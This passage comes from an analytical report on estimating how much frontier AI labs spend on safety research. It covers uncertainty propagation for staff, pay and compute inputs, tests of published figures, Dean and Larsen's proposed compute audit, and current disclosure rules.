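The estimator could report the result as "about $0.7 billion a year under the narrow definition (90% interval $0.2 billion to $2 billion, assuming independent errors)". Writing "$687 million" would suggest more precision than any of the inputs has.

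### Errors that move together

If all three inputs are too high or too low together, their log-ranges add, rather than the squares of their log-ranges. The range is then 43-fold, from $105 million to $4.5 billion, which is the same range that multiplying the extremes gives. An estimator who multiplies the extremes should therefore have a reason to think the three inputs err in the same direction together.

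Partial correlation gives something in between. With the same correlation ρ between every pair of inputs (0 for independent errors, 1 for errors that move in lockstep), the formula is:

L² = L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + 2ρ(L₁L₂ + L₁L₃ + L₂L₃)

At ρ = 0.5, L² in example A nearly doubles to 9.4, and the range widens to between about $0.15 billion and $3.2 billion, a 22-fold spread.

Errors in the inputs could plausibly be correlated in either direction. A lab with more money than outsiders realise may have more safety staff, pay them better and give them more compute, so an estimate would be too low on all three. But if a headcount is too high because it includes junior support staff, their average pay is probably lower than assumed, and the two errors partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 between staff and pay, with no other correlations, would narrow the range in example A to about sixfold.

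Nobody can measure these correlations from outside, so even careful modellers guess them. Epoch AI used 0.5 for the correlation between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of Google's internal compute. It sampled Google's stock of Nvidia chips independently of Google's stock of its own chips, though it acknowledged that one could argue for a positive or a negative correlation. Calculating the interval at both 0 and 0.5 takes a few minutes and shows how much the interval depends on the guess.

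Shares of the same total are correlated because they must add up to 100%. If safety's share of compute is higher than assumed, some other share must be lower. Paciornik and colleagues warn about this in an example on cattle manure, where the fractions going to different storage systems must add up to one. If an estimator samples the shares for customers, capabilities and safety independently, they can add up to more than 100% of the lab's compute.

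Shared errors matter even more when the estimator adds up several labs. Four labs like the one in example A would spend about $3.2 billion in total. If the errors in the four estimates were all independent, that total would have only a threefold range, because an overestimate for one lab would often offset an underestimate for another. But an estimator who applies Anthropic's pay to all four labs makes the same pay error four times, and it does not cancel. If every error were common to all four labs, the total would have the same ninefold range as the estimate for a single lab.

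### Example B: a lab that discloses a compute share

The second lab has the same staff and pay, but the estimator also has an annual R&D compute figure of $10 billion to $18 billion and a safety share of 4% to 10%. These inputs are also illustrative, though they resemble Anthropic's. A disclosed share still needs a range, because it may cover only a single week or leave out mixed-purpose work.

| $ billion a year | Calculation | Centre | 90% interval |
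|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100–300 FTE × $0.7–2.5 million | 0.23 | 0.10–0.53 |
| Safety compute | $10–18 billion × 4–10% | 0.85 | 0.49–1.46 |
| Sum | | 1.1 | 0.7–1.8 |

The squares rule gives the first two rows, which are products. The last row is a sum, and for sums the variances add in dollars, not in logarithms. With σ = L ÷ 3.29, each part has:

mean = centre × e^(σ²/2)

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1)

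Estimated spending on pay has a mean of $0.26 billion and a standard deviation of $0.14 billion. For compute, the mean is $0.90 billion and the standard deviation is $0.30 billion. The sum has a mean of $1.16 billion and a standard deviation of √(0.14² + 0.30²), or about $0.33 billion. A lognormal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of $1.1 billion and a 90% interval of $0.7 billion to $1.8 billion. The example leaves out payments to outsiders, which the estimator would add as a third part.

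The range now spans a factor of 2.6 instead of nine, and the chance of being wrong by more than a factor of two falls from about 30% to about 2%. The disclosed share explains only part of this improvement, because example B also uses a fairly good figure for R&D compute. The next table shows the effect of each separately, using a range of 1% to 10% where the share is unknown and $7 billion to $28 billion where R&D compute is unknown.

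| What the estimator knows | 90% interval, $ billion | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (example A) | 0.2–2.0 | 9 |
| R&D compute only | 0.3–1.7 | 6 |
| Safety share only | 0.6–2.3 | 4 |
| Both (example B) | 0.7–1.8 | 2.6 |

To calculate a lab's safety spending, outsiders need both the share that goes to safety and the total it is a share of, such as the lab's compute bill. Publishing only one of these helps only partly. For a listed company, the total is often available anyway, so the share is more useful to ask for.

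The compute range in example B would fit Anthropic only in the first half of 2026, when its R&D compute ran at about $13 billion a year on the earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If R&D still took 73% of that, R&D compute would be about $29 billion a year, far above the range, and a 6% safety share would be roughly $1.7 billion. At a company growing this fast, an interval estimated for one period can be wrong for the next within months.

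Epoch AI's estimates of total compute for five labs at the end of 2025 show the value of disclosure. One of the five is xAI, listed under its new name, SpaceXAI.

| | H100-equivalents, 90% interval | High ÷ low | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | SpaceX's S-1 and company statements |
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
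| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's memo |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |

Epoch AI attributes the wide ranges for DeepMind and Meta to uncertainty about how the parent companies divide their compute. The size of their chip stocks is known fairly well. This resembles the row in the previous table where R&D compute is known but the safety share is not.

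Subtracting other spending from a total is a worse way to estimate safety spending than adding up the safety items. Suppose an estimator knows that capabilities work takes 94% of R&D compute, give or take two percentage points, and treats the remaining 6% as safety. The two-point error is about 2% of the capabilities figure but a third of the safety figure. Profit estimates have the same weakness. When Epoch AI estimated the profit margin on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, its 90% interval was 20 percentage points wide after subtracting inference costs and 40 points wide after also subtracting the other running costs.

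### Keep definitions in separate scenarios

A 90% interval describes uncertainty about a fact. Whether content moderation counts as safety spending is a question of definition, and looking inside the lab would not settle it. A lab has a narrow total that excludes moderation and a broad total that includes it, and both are correct.

Suppose the narrow count in example A is 100 to 300 people and the broad count is four times as large, as at the invented lab with 60 narrow and 240 broad safety staff. Keeping the pay and the cost multiple unchanged gives:

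| | Staff range | Centre, $ billion | 90% interval, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 100–300 | 0.7 | 0.2–2.0 |
| Broad definition | 400–1,200 | 2.7 | 0.9–8.2 |
| Both in one range | 100–1,200 | 1.4 | 0.3–6.5 |

The broad row's estimate is too high, since moderators cost less than researchers and use less compute. The last row has a bigger problem, because its central estimate of $1.4 billion matches no definition that anyone has proposed. A reader who wants the narrow figure gets an estimate twice as high as it should be, with a 23-fold range when a ninefold range was available. More research would not narrow the 23-fold range much, because the largest part of it comes from the choice of definition.

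Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a good example of how to lay out the results. It forecasts that 61, 235 or 528 notable AI models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training by 2030, in its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios respectively. The scenarios differ in three inputs, including investment in the largest training run. Each has its own interval, which covers uncertainty only in the inputs that all three share. A safety estimate can similarly give a figure and an interval for each definition of safety spending. Unlike definitions, though, Epoch AI's scenarios are different possible futures, and only one of them can happen.

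Some doubts that look like questions of definition are questions of fact, and belong inside the interval. One is how many of its human-feedback staff a lab would have employed for commercial reasons alone, even if only its managers could estimate the number. Another is which meaning the speaker of an ambiguous statement intended. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, for example, could have covered only computing equipment or whole data centres. Epoch AI gave the first reading a 90% probability and the second 10%, and its simulation drew from both. An estimator could treat the two press readings of Anthropic's 12% in the same way until someone checks the original wording.

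Epoch AI is less strict about DeepMind. It is unsure where DeepMind's work ends and the rest of Google's begins, but judged its range for Google's allocation wide enough to cover that uncertainty. This is reasonable when the choice of boundary affects the estimate much less than the other inputs do. For safety spending, though, the choice can change the estimate fourfold, as much as the full range of the cost multiple, the most uncertain input in example A.

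### Proxies that share a flaw

An estimator will often have two or more figures for the same quantity, such as two counts of safety staff. Averaging them narrows the range only to the extent that their errors are independent. For *n* equally good figures, each with squared log-range V, of which a part S is common to all of them:

L² of the average = S + (V − S) ÷ n

Suppose each count has a threefold range, so V is 1.21. Combining two fully independent counts would narrow the range to 2.2-fold. If half of V comes from a flaw that all the counts share, combining two counts gives a 2.6-fold range, ten give 2.3-fold, and even a thousand would be no better than two independent counts.

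Author lists, counts of safety papers and McAleese's staff guesses, which he based partly on research output, all depend on what a lab publishes. If a lab keeps half of its safety work secret, estimates from all three will be too low, even if they agree closely. Their agreement would be evidence about the lab's published work but only very weak evidence about the rest.

The formula also assumes that the shared flaw is as likely to push the result up as down. When the direction is known, as with lists of names that miss people who never publish, the estimator should shift the whole range before combining any estimates. Paciornik and colleagues likewise tell inventory compilers to look for bias and correct it first, since a precise estimate has limited value if it is inaccurate. Several lists that all give about 100 people are precise, but if the lab has 200, a narrow interval around 100 is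 worse than a wide one.

OpenAI's total compute is a better example of two methods supporting each other. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power capacity and 1.64 million from cloud spending. The agreement is informative because an error in either the power or the spending data would affect only one of the estimates. For the end of 2024, the same two models were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000, which is a reason not to read too much into one close match. Epoch AI kept the power model, which needs fewer assumptions, rather than averaging the two.

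Two flawed proxies can help bound the true figure if one is usually too low and the other usually too high. A list of names usually gives a minimum for safety staff, while the published safety share usually gives a maximum for safety's share of projects. For OpenAI, pay for about 200 safety staff at the central loaded cost gives a floor of around $0.3 billion. Applying an assumed published share of 30% to R&D compute of about $8 billion, Epoch AI's figure for 2025, gives a ceiling of $2.4 billion, or $3.2 billion if the share is applied instead to the $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft. The range is wide, but the true figure probably lies within it. Averaging the floor and ceiling would discard what is known about the direction of each error.

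### Which input to improve first

Each input's share of the uncertainty in a product is its L² divided by the total L². Example B is partly a sum, so the estimator first splits the variance in dollars between pay and compute, then uses the same rule to divide each part among its inputs.

| Share of the total uncertainty | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 25% | 8% |
| Loaded cost | 34% | 10% |
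| Total cost ÷ pay | 40% | not used |
| R&D compute | not used | 24% |
| Safety share of R&D compute | not used | 58% |

In example A, no single input accounts for most of the uncertainty. Knowing the cost multiple exactly would cut the range from ninefold to 5.4-fold, knowing pay exactly would cut it to 5.9-fold, and knowing headcount exactly would cut it to 6.6-fold. These differences are small, so it may be best to start with the input that is easiest to improve. An outsider can check part of a staff list with one well-placed insider, but has almost no way to measure the cost multiple.

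In Example B, the inputs contribute much less equally to the uncertainty. A perfect count of the safety staff would narrow the range only from 2.6-fold to 2.5-fold, so weeks spent matching names on author lists would improve the estimate very little. Knowing the exact safety share would narrow it to 1.8-fold. It would therefore be most useful to ask such a lab for a better version of the figure it has already published, such as a full-year average with the category definitions attached.

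The ranking of the sources of uncertainty changes as the inputs improve. If the estimator narrows the cost multiple in example A from a fourfold to a twofold range, loaded cost becomes the largest source, accounting for about half of the remaining uncertainty.

The input ranges can be rough. The European Environment Agency's *Uncertainties* suggests that round values such as 10%, 20% and 50% are probably precise enough. It cites a 2002 exercise in which changing one parameter's uncertainty range by a factor of three made no significant difference to the uncertainty of a whole emissions inventory. A safety estimate has far fewer inputs than a national inventory, so each one matters more, but widening the staff range in example A from threefold to fourfold only raises the overall range from about 9-fold to 10-fold. The cost multiple still ranks first, now tied with staff.

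## Test an estimate before relying on it

An interval covers only the errors the estimator thought of. If a department is missing from the staff list, the interval will be in the wrong place however carefully the estimator calculated it. An estimate therefore needs checking against other evidence, preferably a figure the lab has disclosed.

### Compare it with a disclosed figure

Anthropic is the best lab to test an estimate on because it has published the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety. The methods give very different shares for Anthropic.

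| Method | Safety share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 40 FTE (2025) | 2% | About 2,000 employees in February 2026 |
| Olson's count (2026), Anthropic's part | At most 8.5% | The same 2,000 employees |
| Published research | 40% (illustrative) | Publications |
| Anthropic's own measurement | 6% | R&D compute in one week of July 2026 |

The 8.5% assumes that all of the roughly 170 people whom Olson's count leaves for Anthropic and Google DeepMind work at Anthropic.

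These shares have three different totals, so they can all be right. They conflict only if no believable conversion between the totals reconciles them. To convert a staff share into a compute share, the estimator needs to know how much compute a safety researcher uses compared with other researchers. If *f* is safety's share of the research staff and *c* is its share of R&D compute, that ratio is:

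*k* = *c*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *c*)]

The next table assumes that half of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were researchers and calculates the *k* that would produce the disclosed 6%.

| Safety staff at Anthropic | Share of researchers | Compute per safety researcher, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (McAleese) | 4% | 1.5 |
| 85 (half of the 170) | 8.5% | 0.7 |
| 170 (all of them) | 17% | 0.3 |

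Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute, so *k* is probably below 1 and McAleese's count of 40 safety researchers looks too low. If safety researchers used half as much compute as their colleagues, Anthropic would need about 113 of them to reach 6%, nearly three times his figure. But if only a third of the employees were researchers, his 40 people would be 6% of them, and the gap would disappear at *k* = 1. An undercount probably explains some of the disagreement, and the rest comes from comparing different totals.

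The publication share is harder to test. If safety projects are 5 to 10 times as likely to be published as other projects, correcting for this lowers the 40% to between 6% and 12%. But the ratio of 5 to 10 was derived from the disclosed 6%, so the agreement with that figure is circular. A fair test would apply the same ratio to a second lab that discloses its compute share.

Anthropic's figure is a rough benchmark because it covers one week and counts mixed-purpose work as capabilities work. A method that puts safety's share of Anthropic's R&D compute at 4% or 9% does not fail the test, but one that puts it at 1% or 30% probably does.

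### Would a second analyst get the same count?

Two analysts should apply the same written rules separately and then compare their results item by item. Comparing only the totals can hide most of the disagreement. Suppose each analyst labels 30 of 100 publications as safety research, but only 20 are on both lists. Both report a share of 30%, yet they disagree about the 20 publications that appear on only one list.

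Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two analysts agree on 80 of the 100 publications, with both labeling 20 as safety and 60 as not safety. Each labels 30% as safety, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 20 disputed publications, most of which will probably be mixed-purpose work, show which rule needs rewriting.

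The analysts don't have to agree about what the research achieves. Two of them can both file a project on human feedback under mixed-purpose work while disagreeing about whether it made any model safer. Westover and Sheffield draw the same distinction for capabilities work.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* can't pass this test, because the last step for each organisation is an intuitive guess that a second analyst can't repeat. For two rows, readers gave corrected figures that were 1.3 and 1.8 times his. The table's bottom row also gives 645 technical FTE, but the rows sum to 629, the total in his text (the 604 figure leaves out organisations that have closed). One reader noticed an organisation listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, and it now has a single row of 30.

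Finke's study of lab publications, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, is much easier to repeat because he published his code. But he introduces it as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the real question is doubtful. Several analysts could run his code, get identical results, and all miss the papers on Anthropic's separate alignment blog.

### What a forecast for the field says about one lab

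McAleese's 2022 forecast for the whole field came out about 20% below his 2025 count. It would be a mistake to attach "plus or minus 20%" to his figure of 40 for Anthropic, because errors in single rows partly cancel when he adds up the table. If every row has the same percentage error and the errors are independent, then:

error of the total = error of one row × √(n₁² + n₂² + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

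Here each n is one organisation's FTE. For the active organisations in McAleese's table, the square root is about 109 and the sum is 604, so the total's percentage error is about 18% of a single row's. If each row were typically off by 100%, the total would typically be off by about 18%.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel, but the labs are too small a part of the field for the forecast to reveal them. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had twice as many safety staff as he counted, the field's total would rise by 14%, less than the forecast's error.

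McAleese also made both the forecast and the count, so a better test is to write down a range before a lab discloses the number. If an estimator's 90% intervals are well calibrated, they will contain all ten of ten later disclosures about 35% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Only seven hits out of ten would therefore suggest that the ranges are too narrow. Labs disclose safety figures too rarely to provide ten cases, so the estimator could practise on other numbers disclosed in filings, such as headcount and compute bills.

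The prediction has to be for a specific period. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that the company's spending is growing fast enough to double every six months. An estimator who multiplied a correct safety share by a six-month-old compute bill would get half the right amount, and might wrongly blame the share.

### Do the methods rank the labs alike?

Some readers care more about which lab does the most on safety than about the amount it spends. People in Finke's social circle generally rank Anthropic first, with DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second. The available counts only partly support this ranking.

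| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTE, 2025 (McAleese) | 40 | 30 | 15 | not listed |
| Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 46 | 40 | 28 | 0 |
| Full-time safety staff, 2026 (Olson and Mentat) | about 170 with DeepMind | about 170 with Anthropic | about 200 | 2–3 |
| Safety share of job adverts, May 2026 | 4% | 9% | not given | not given |

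xAI is last in both rows that include it, by a margin far larger than any likely counting error. The order of the other three depends on the method. OpenAI has the fewest safety staff in McAleese's count and the most in Olson's, which probably uses a broader definition.

Dividing by company size doesn't settle the ranking either. OpenAI's 200 people were 4.4% of its employees. Anthropic's share would be higher only if at least 89 of the 170 worked there, and nobody has published the split. DeepMind ranks ahead of Anthropic in the job adverts, but it advertises almost no sales jobs, which raises its percentage.

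The first two rows give the same order, but this is weaker support than it seems because two random rankings of three labs match one time in six. McAleese's guesses also rest partly on research output, so the two rows aren't independent. The evidence is good enough to say that xAI's visible safety effort is much smaller than the others', but not to rank Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI by safety spending.

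### Trace a published figure to its source

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on a reference website about AI risk, gives the following dollar estimates for individual labs in 2025.

| | Safety spending | Safety share of budget | Source for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $400–700 million | 5–8% | A footnote: "Author estimates" |
| Google DeepMind | $300–600 million | 3–5% | None |
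| OpenAI | $200–400 million | 1–3% | None of its own |

According to the footnote, the author based the estimates on Anthropic's public statements about the size and focus of its safety team. The footnote doesn't cite a statement, a team size or a calculation, so readers can't trace the estimates any further. Anthropic didn't give a team size in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey either. OpenAI's 1–3% appears in the same footnoted sentence, but Anthropic's statements about its own team aren't evidence for OpenAI's spending. The only explanation elsewhere on the page is a remark that OpenAI's safety spending fell after staff left.

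The next check is arithmetic. For Anthropic, $400–700 million is 5–8% of $8–8.75 billion, which fits the page's range for the company's operating costs. For OpenAI, the page gives operating costs of about $14 billion, and 1% of that is $140 million, not $200 million. The page also lists staff, training compute and safety separately, but it doesn't explain whether a safety researcher's pay counts under staff or safety.

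Other figures on the page can now be checked, and several are far off. OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 were $34 billion, about 2.4 times the page's figure. If OpenAI spent $200–400 million on safety, that was 0.6–1.2% of its costs, so the page's dollar range and percentage range probably can't both be right. For Anthropic, the page divides safety spending by revenue of $9 billion to get 4.4–7.8%, but that $9 billion is a run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI used revenue of $4.5 billion for the whole year, which would double the result to 8.9–15.6%.

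None of this proves the $400–700 million figure wrong. Applying the 6% share from July 2026 to Anthropic's 2025 R&D compute of $4.1 billion gives $246 million. Adding 40 to 170 safety staff at $1.5 million each brings the total to between $306 million and $501 million, which overlaps the page's range. But the page's range was a guess, so the overlap could be luck. Anthropic's 6% doesn't confirm the page's 5–8% either, because the 6% is a share of research compute and the 5–8% is a share of all costs.

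### How a guess becomes a fact

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure* states its limits fairly openly. It says that its cost allocations rest partly on the author's inference, lists safety spending as undisclosed at all three labs, and calls comparisons between them approximate. The website rates the page's quality at 53 out of 100. Someone who sees the numbers quoted elsewhere won't see these warnings.

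On the same website, *Safety Spending at Scale* states that some labs, such as Anthropic, "already allocate 5-8%" to safety. It drops the words "author estimates" and uses the figure to support a recommendation that labs consider committing to a minimum share. A reader who finds the percentage on both pages might count them as two sources, but the second page's only evidence for it is a link to the first.

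*Safety Spending at Scale* gives $400–700 million as the internal safety spending of all frontier labs together, but *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* gives the same range for Anthropic alone and a total of $0.9–1.7 billion for the three labs. Using that total would raise the second page's worldwide estimate from $0.7–1.25 billion to $1.2–2.25 billion. Elsewhere, the website gives current worldwide spending as about $500 million or as $500 million to $1 billion.

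Figures with a real source can change in the same way. EconoTimes and 凤凰网, for example, attached Anthropic's 12% to different quantities. Readers can check that figure against Anthropic's own wording, but the 5–8% has no original source to check.

A quick way to test for copying is to list each place a number appears, with the source cited there, the total the number refers to and the year it covers. Appearances that trace back to the same guess count as one piece of evidence. If the total or the year changes as the number is copied, readers should discard the later versions.

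### When better information arrived

Leaks and filings have let people check some outside estimates of labs' total finances. The specimen page was wrong by a factor of 2.4 about OpenAI's costs, while Epoch AI's revenue assumption for Anthropic, which came from press reports of the company's own projections, was within 2%. This suggests that access to inside information matters more than a clever method. No outside estimate of a lab's safety budget has yet been checked this way.

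The US Central Intelligence Agency estimated Soviet military spending by counting weapons, troops and other items and multiplying them by estimated prices, much as an outsider multiplies a lab's safety staff by loaded cost. In 1976 it raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had new information about prices. Its count of Soviet forces barely changed. An estimate of a lab's safety spending could be just as wrong, even with an accurate staff list, if the assumed cost per person is wrong.

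The revision shows that an estimate from a well-funded organisation with years of practice could change by a factor of nearly two when one input improved. It doesn't measure the agency's error, because economists continued to dispute what the Soviet Union spent.

*Safety Spending at Scale* offers historical comparisons, such as drug companies spending 15–25% of their research budgets on safety. Even if those figures are right, they can't show how accurately outsiders would have estimated that spending.

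### What each method can support

Estimates would still need these tests even with better disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing of labs' compute records could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That is precise enough for their purpose of limiting the large share that goes to capabilities. But if the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that safety research receives in their illustrative disclosure.

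The error sizes below are judgements based mostly on worked examples, because nobody has measured these errors directly. They apply only if the definition of safety stays fixed, since changing it can alter the result by a further factor of four or more.

| Method | What it measures | Likely bias | Rough size of error | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of safety staff | People whose safety work is visible | Too low | Factor of 1.3 to 3 | A minimum headcount |
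| Staff × loaded cost | Safety payroll | Too low as a measure of all safety spending | Factor of 1.5 for pay, plus the headcount error | A floor in dollars |
| Job adverts | Open vacancies | Safety share too high if its posts fill slowly | Factor of 3 | Whether and when a lab is hiring |
| Safety share of publications | What the lab chooses to publish | Too high | Factor of 3 to 10 | An upper limit, or a trend at one lab with a steady publication policy |
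| OpenAI's 20% pledge, read as a current share | A promise based on 2023 compute | Too high | Factor of 10 to 40 | What the company promised |
| A lab's own compute share × its R&D compute | Safety compute under the lab's definition | Too low if mixed-purpose work counts as capabilities | Factor of 1.7 | A dollar range for that lab and period |
| Another lab's compute share | How the other lab divides its compute | Probably too high | Factor of up to 6, and more for xAI | A high case |
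| Published figure with no traceable source | Its author's opinion | Unknown | Unknown | No claim about spending |

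## Judge a lab's own figures and how they could be audited

A lab can measure things about itself that outsiders can only estimate, so its own figure for the safety share is usually the best available. But the lab also decides what counts as safety, which total to divide by, which period to measure and whether to publish the result. A high figure helps a lab recruit and win over legislators, and each of these choices can raise the published figure without anyone lying.

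The choice of period can matter even under a fixed definition. Suppose a lab's weekly safety share averages 6%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the lab measures ten weeks and publishes only the highest, it will report about 7.5% on average. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its week in July this way, but a single week's figure can't rule it out. Publishing every week's share would help much more than announcing one week in advance, because managers could move chips to safety research for the seven days they knew would be measured.

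A lab can also publish an accurate figure that reveals less than it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from August 2026. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. A private version of its account gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Similarly, a lab that describes its safety share as "up to 10%" could have a central estimate of 3%.

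### Dean and Larsen's compute audit

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to check how a company divides its compute. They want companies to be able to prove they are slowing capabilities research, but the same records would also show how much compute goes to safety.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job records its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and the data. It also links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, because a safety experiment could launch work unrelated to safety. For customer traffic, the log identifies the account and the model, and keeps the transcript unless the company has agreed not to retain it. The log also covers the company's internal use of AI, so it would be clear whether a compute total includes the agents that safety researchers use.

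An old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one, so the company next converts all the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. This can change the safety share considerably. Suppose safety researchers use 10,000 hours on H100s, while capabilities researchers use 10,000 hours on chips each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Safety's share is 50% of the chip-hours but only 29% of the H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would let readers redo the calculation.

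The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand, and counts any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work. It also estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with the following split, which does not describe any real company.

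| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19% for serving customers. The proposal's website lists a total of 66% for capabilities, so Dean and Larsen apparently add the 2% to the 64%.

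Even a split this detailed gives different safety shares depending on the denominator. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute, 4.3% of the compute in use and 5.9% of R&D compute. The 5.9% is very close to Anthropic's measured 6%, but the split is only an illustration, so the similarity doesn't support any conclusion.

Every two weeks, the company would publish the split, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction *m* of the non-capabilities compute really went to capabilities work, the chance that a sample of *N* projects includes at least one mislabelled project is roughly:

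1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

A sample of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled one if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, 79% if a twentieth is, and 45% if a fiftieth is. After four reports, the 45% chance rises to 91%. But a mislabelled project in the sample harms the company only if somebody recognises it, and most readers could miss it if the description is vague.

The sample also contains no capabilities projects. That suits Dean and Larsen, who worry about companies hiding capabilities work, but anyone estimating safety spending also has to worry about safety work filed under capabilities. That would make the estimate too low, and no published description would reveal it.

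### What an auditor would have to check

The last step is for an outside auditor to verify the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says the auditor has to check that the compute it can see is split as the company claims, and that the company is not using other compute hidden from the auditor.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Separating safety research from capabilities research is harder, since experiments of both kinds may train similar models on the same chips.

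Bills from cloud companies can help auditors find compute missing from a lab's log. If a lab has paid for 10 billion chip-hours and its log contains 9 billion, a tenth is missing. Bills are less help if another company uses its own chips to do research for the lab. Suppose a lab logs 100 units of compute, 4 of them for safety, and another company uses 25 units on capabilities research for the lab. Safety's share is 4% of the logged compute but 3.2% of all the compute used for the lab's research.

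Dean and Larsen list relabelling capabilities work and using compute outside the company among their biggest worries. They recommend that each report explicitly state that the company is doing neither. They also expect chief executives and boards to check their own records more carefully if a disclosure has legal consequences, to be sure they are not lying.

Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit has strong reasons to cheat. They argue that auditing with additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This assumes that companies adopt the measures and give an auditor enough access to carry them out. Dean and Larsen reached the 6% figure by argument, not by running a trial, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

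If the 6% means percentage points of all compute, the error could exceed the whole safety share. But a company that only publishes its split, without promising to slow down, has less to gain from cheating. So the basic version may be good enough for estimating safety spending, even if it could not enforce a limit on capabilities research.

### What existing rules require

None of the main rules and agreements that cover frontier labs requires them to publish what they spend on safety.

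California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the use of outside assessors but doesn't have to include the safety budget.

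Dean and Larsen suggest adding the compute disclosure to this framework at first, because they want misreporting to carry a penalty. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about a company's compliance with its own framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the central estimate of what one researcher costs a lab in a year. They want to move the disclosure as soon as possible into financial reports, or into regulation with penalties large enough to deter misreporting.

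The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies must also document the compute they used to train each model, but they give this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. These figures would not show the share spent on safety, since most safety experiments are not part of training a released model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models. A rule on safety spending would almost have to take this approach, because a safety team's work usually applies to several models.

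The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to a spending rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money and compute. The code sets no amount, and a company can comply without publishing its own figure.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed on for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. None of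 these commitments includes a spending figure or a date by which the auditors must finish.

A company could meet the December deadline by moving existing staff into a new team, so anyone comparing headcounts from before and after the deadline should check whether the team's members are new to safety work.

It is also unclear how much the new auditors will be able to conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers what a given audit can establish. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under such a scale, a company could not simply call its safety share "audited" if the auditor had only read a summary. The paper also recommends that auditors examine whole organisations and not just single systems, as any check on spending would require.

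### Evaluators inside the lab

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by letting outsiders work inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

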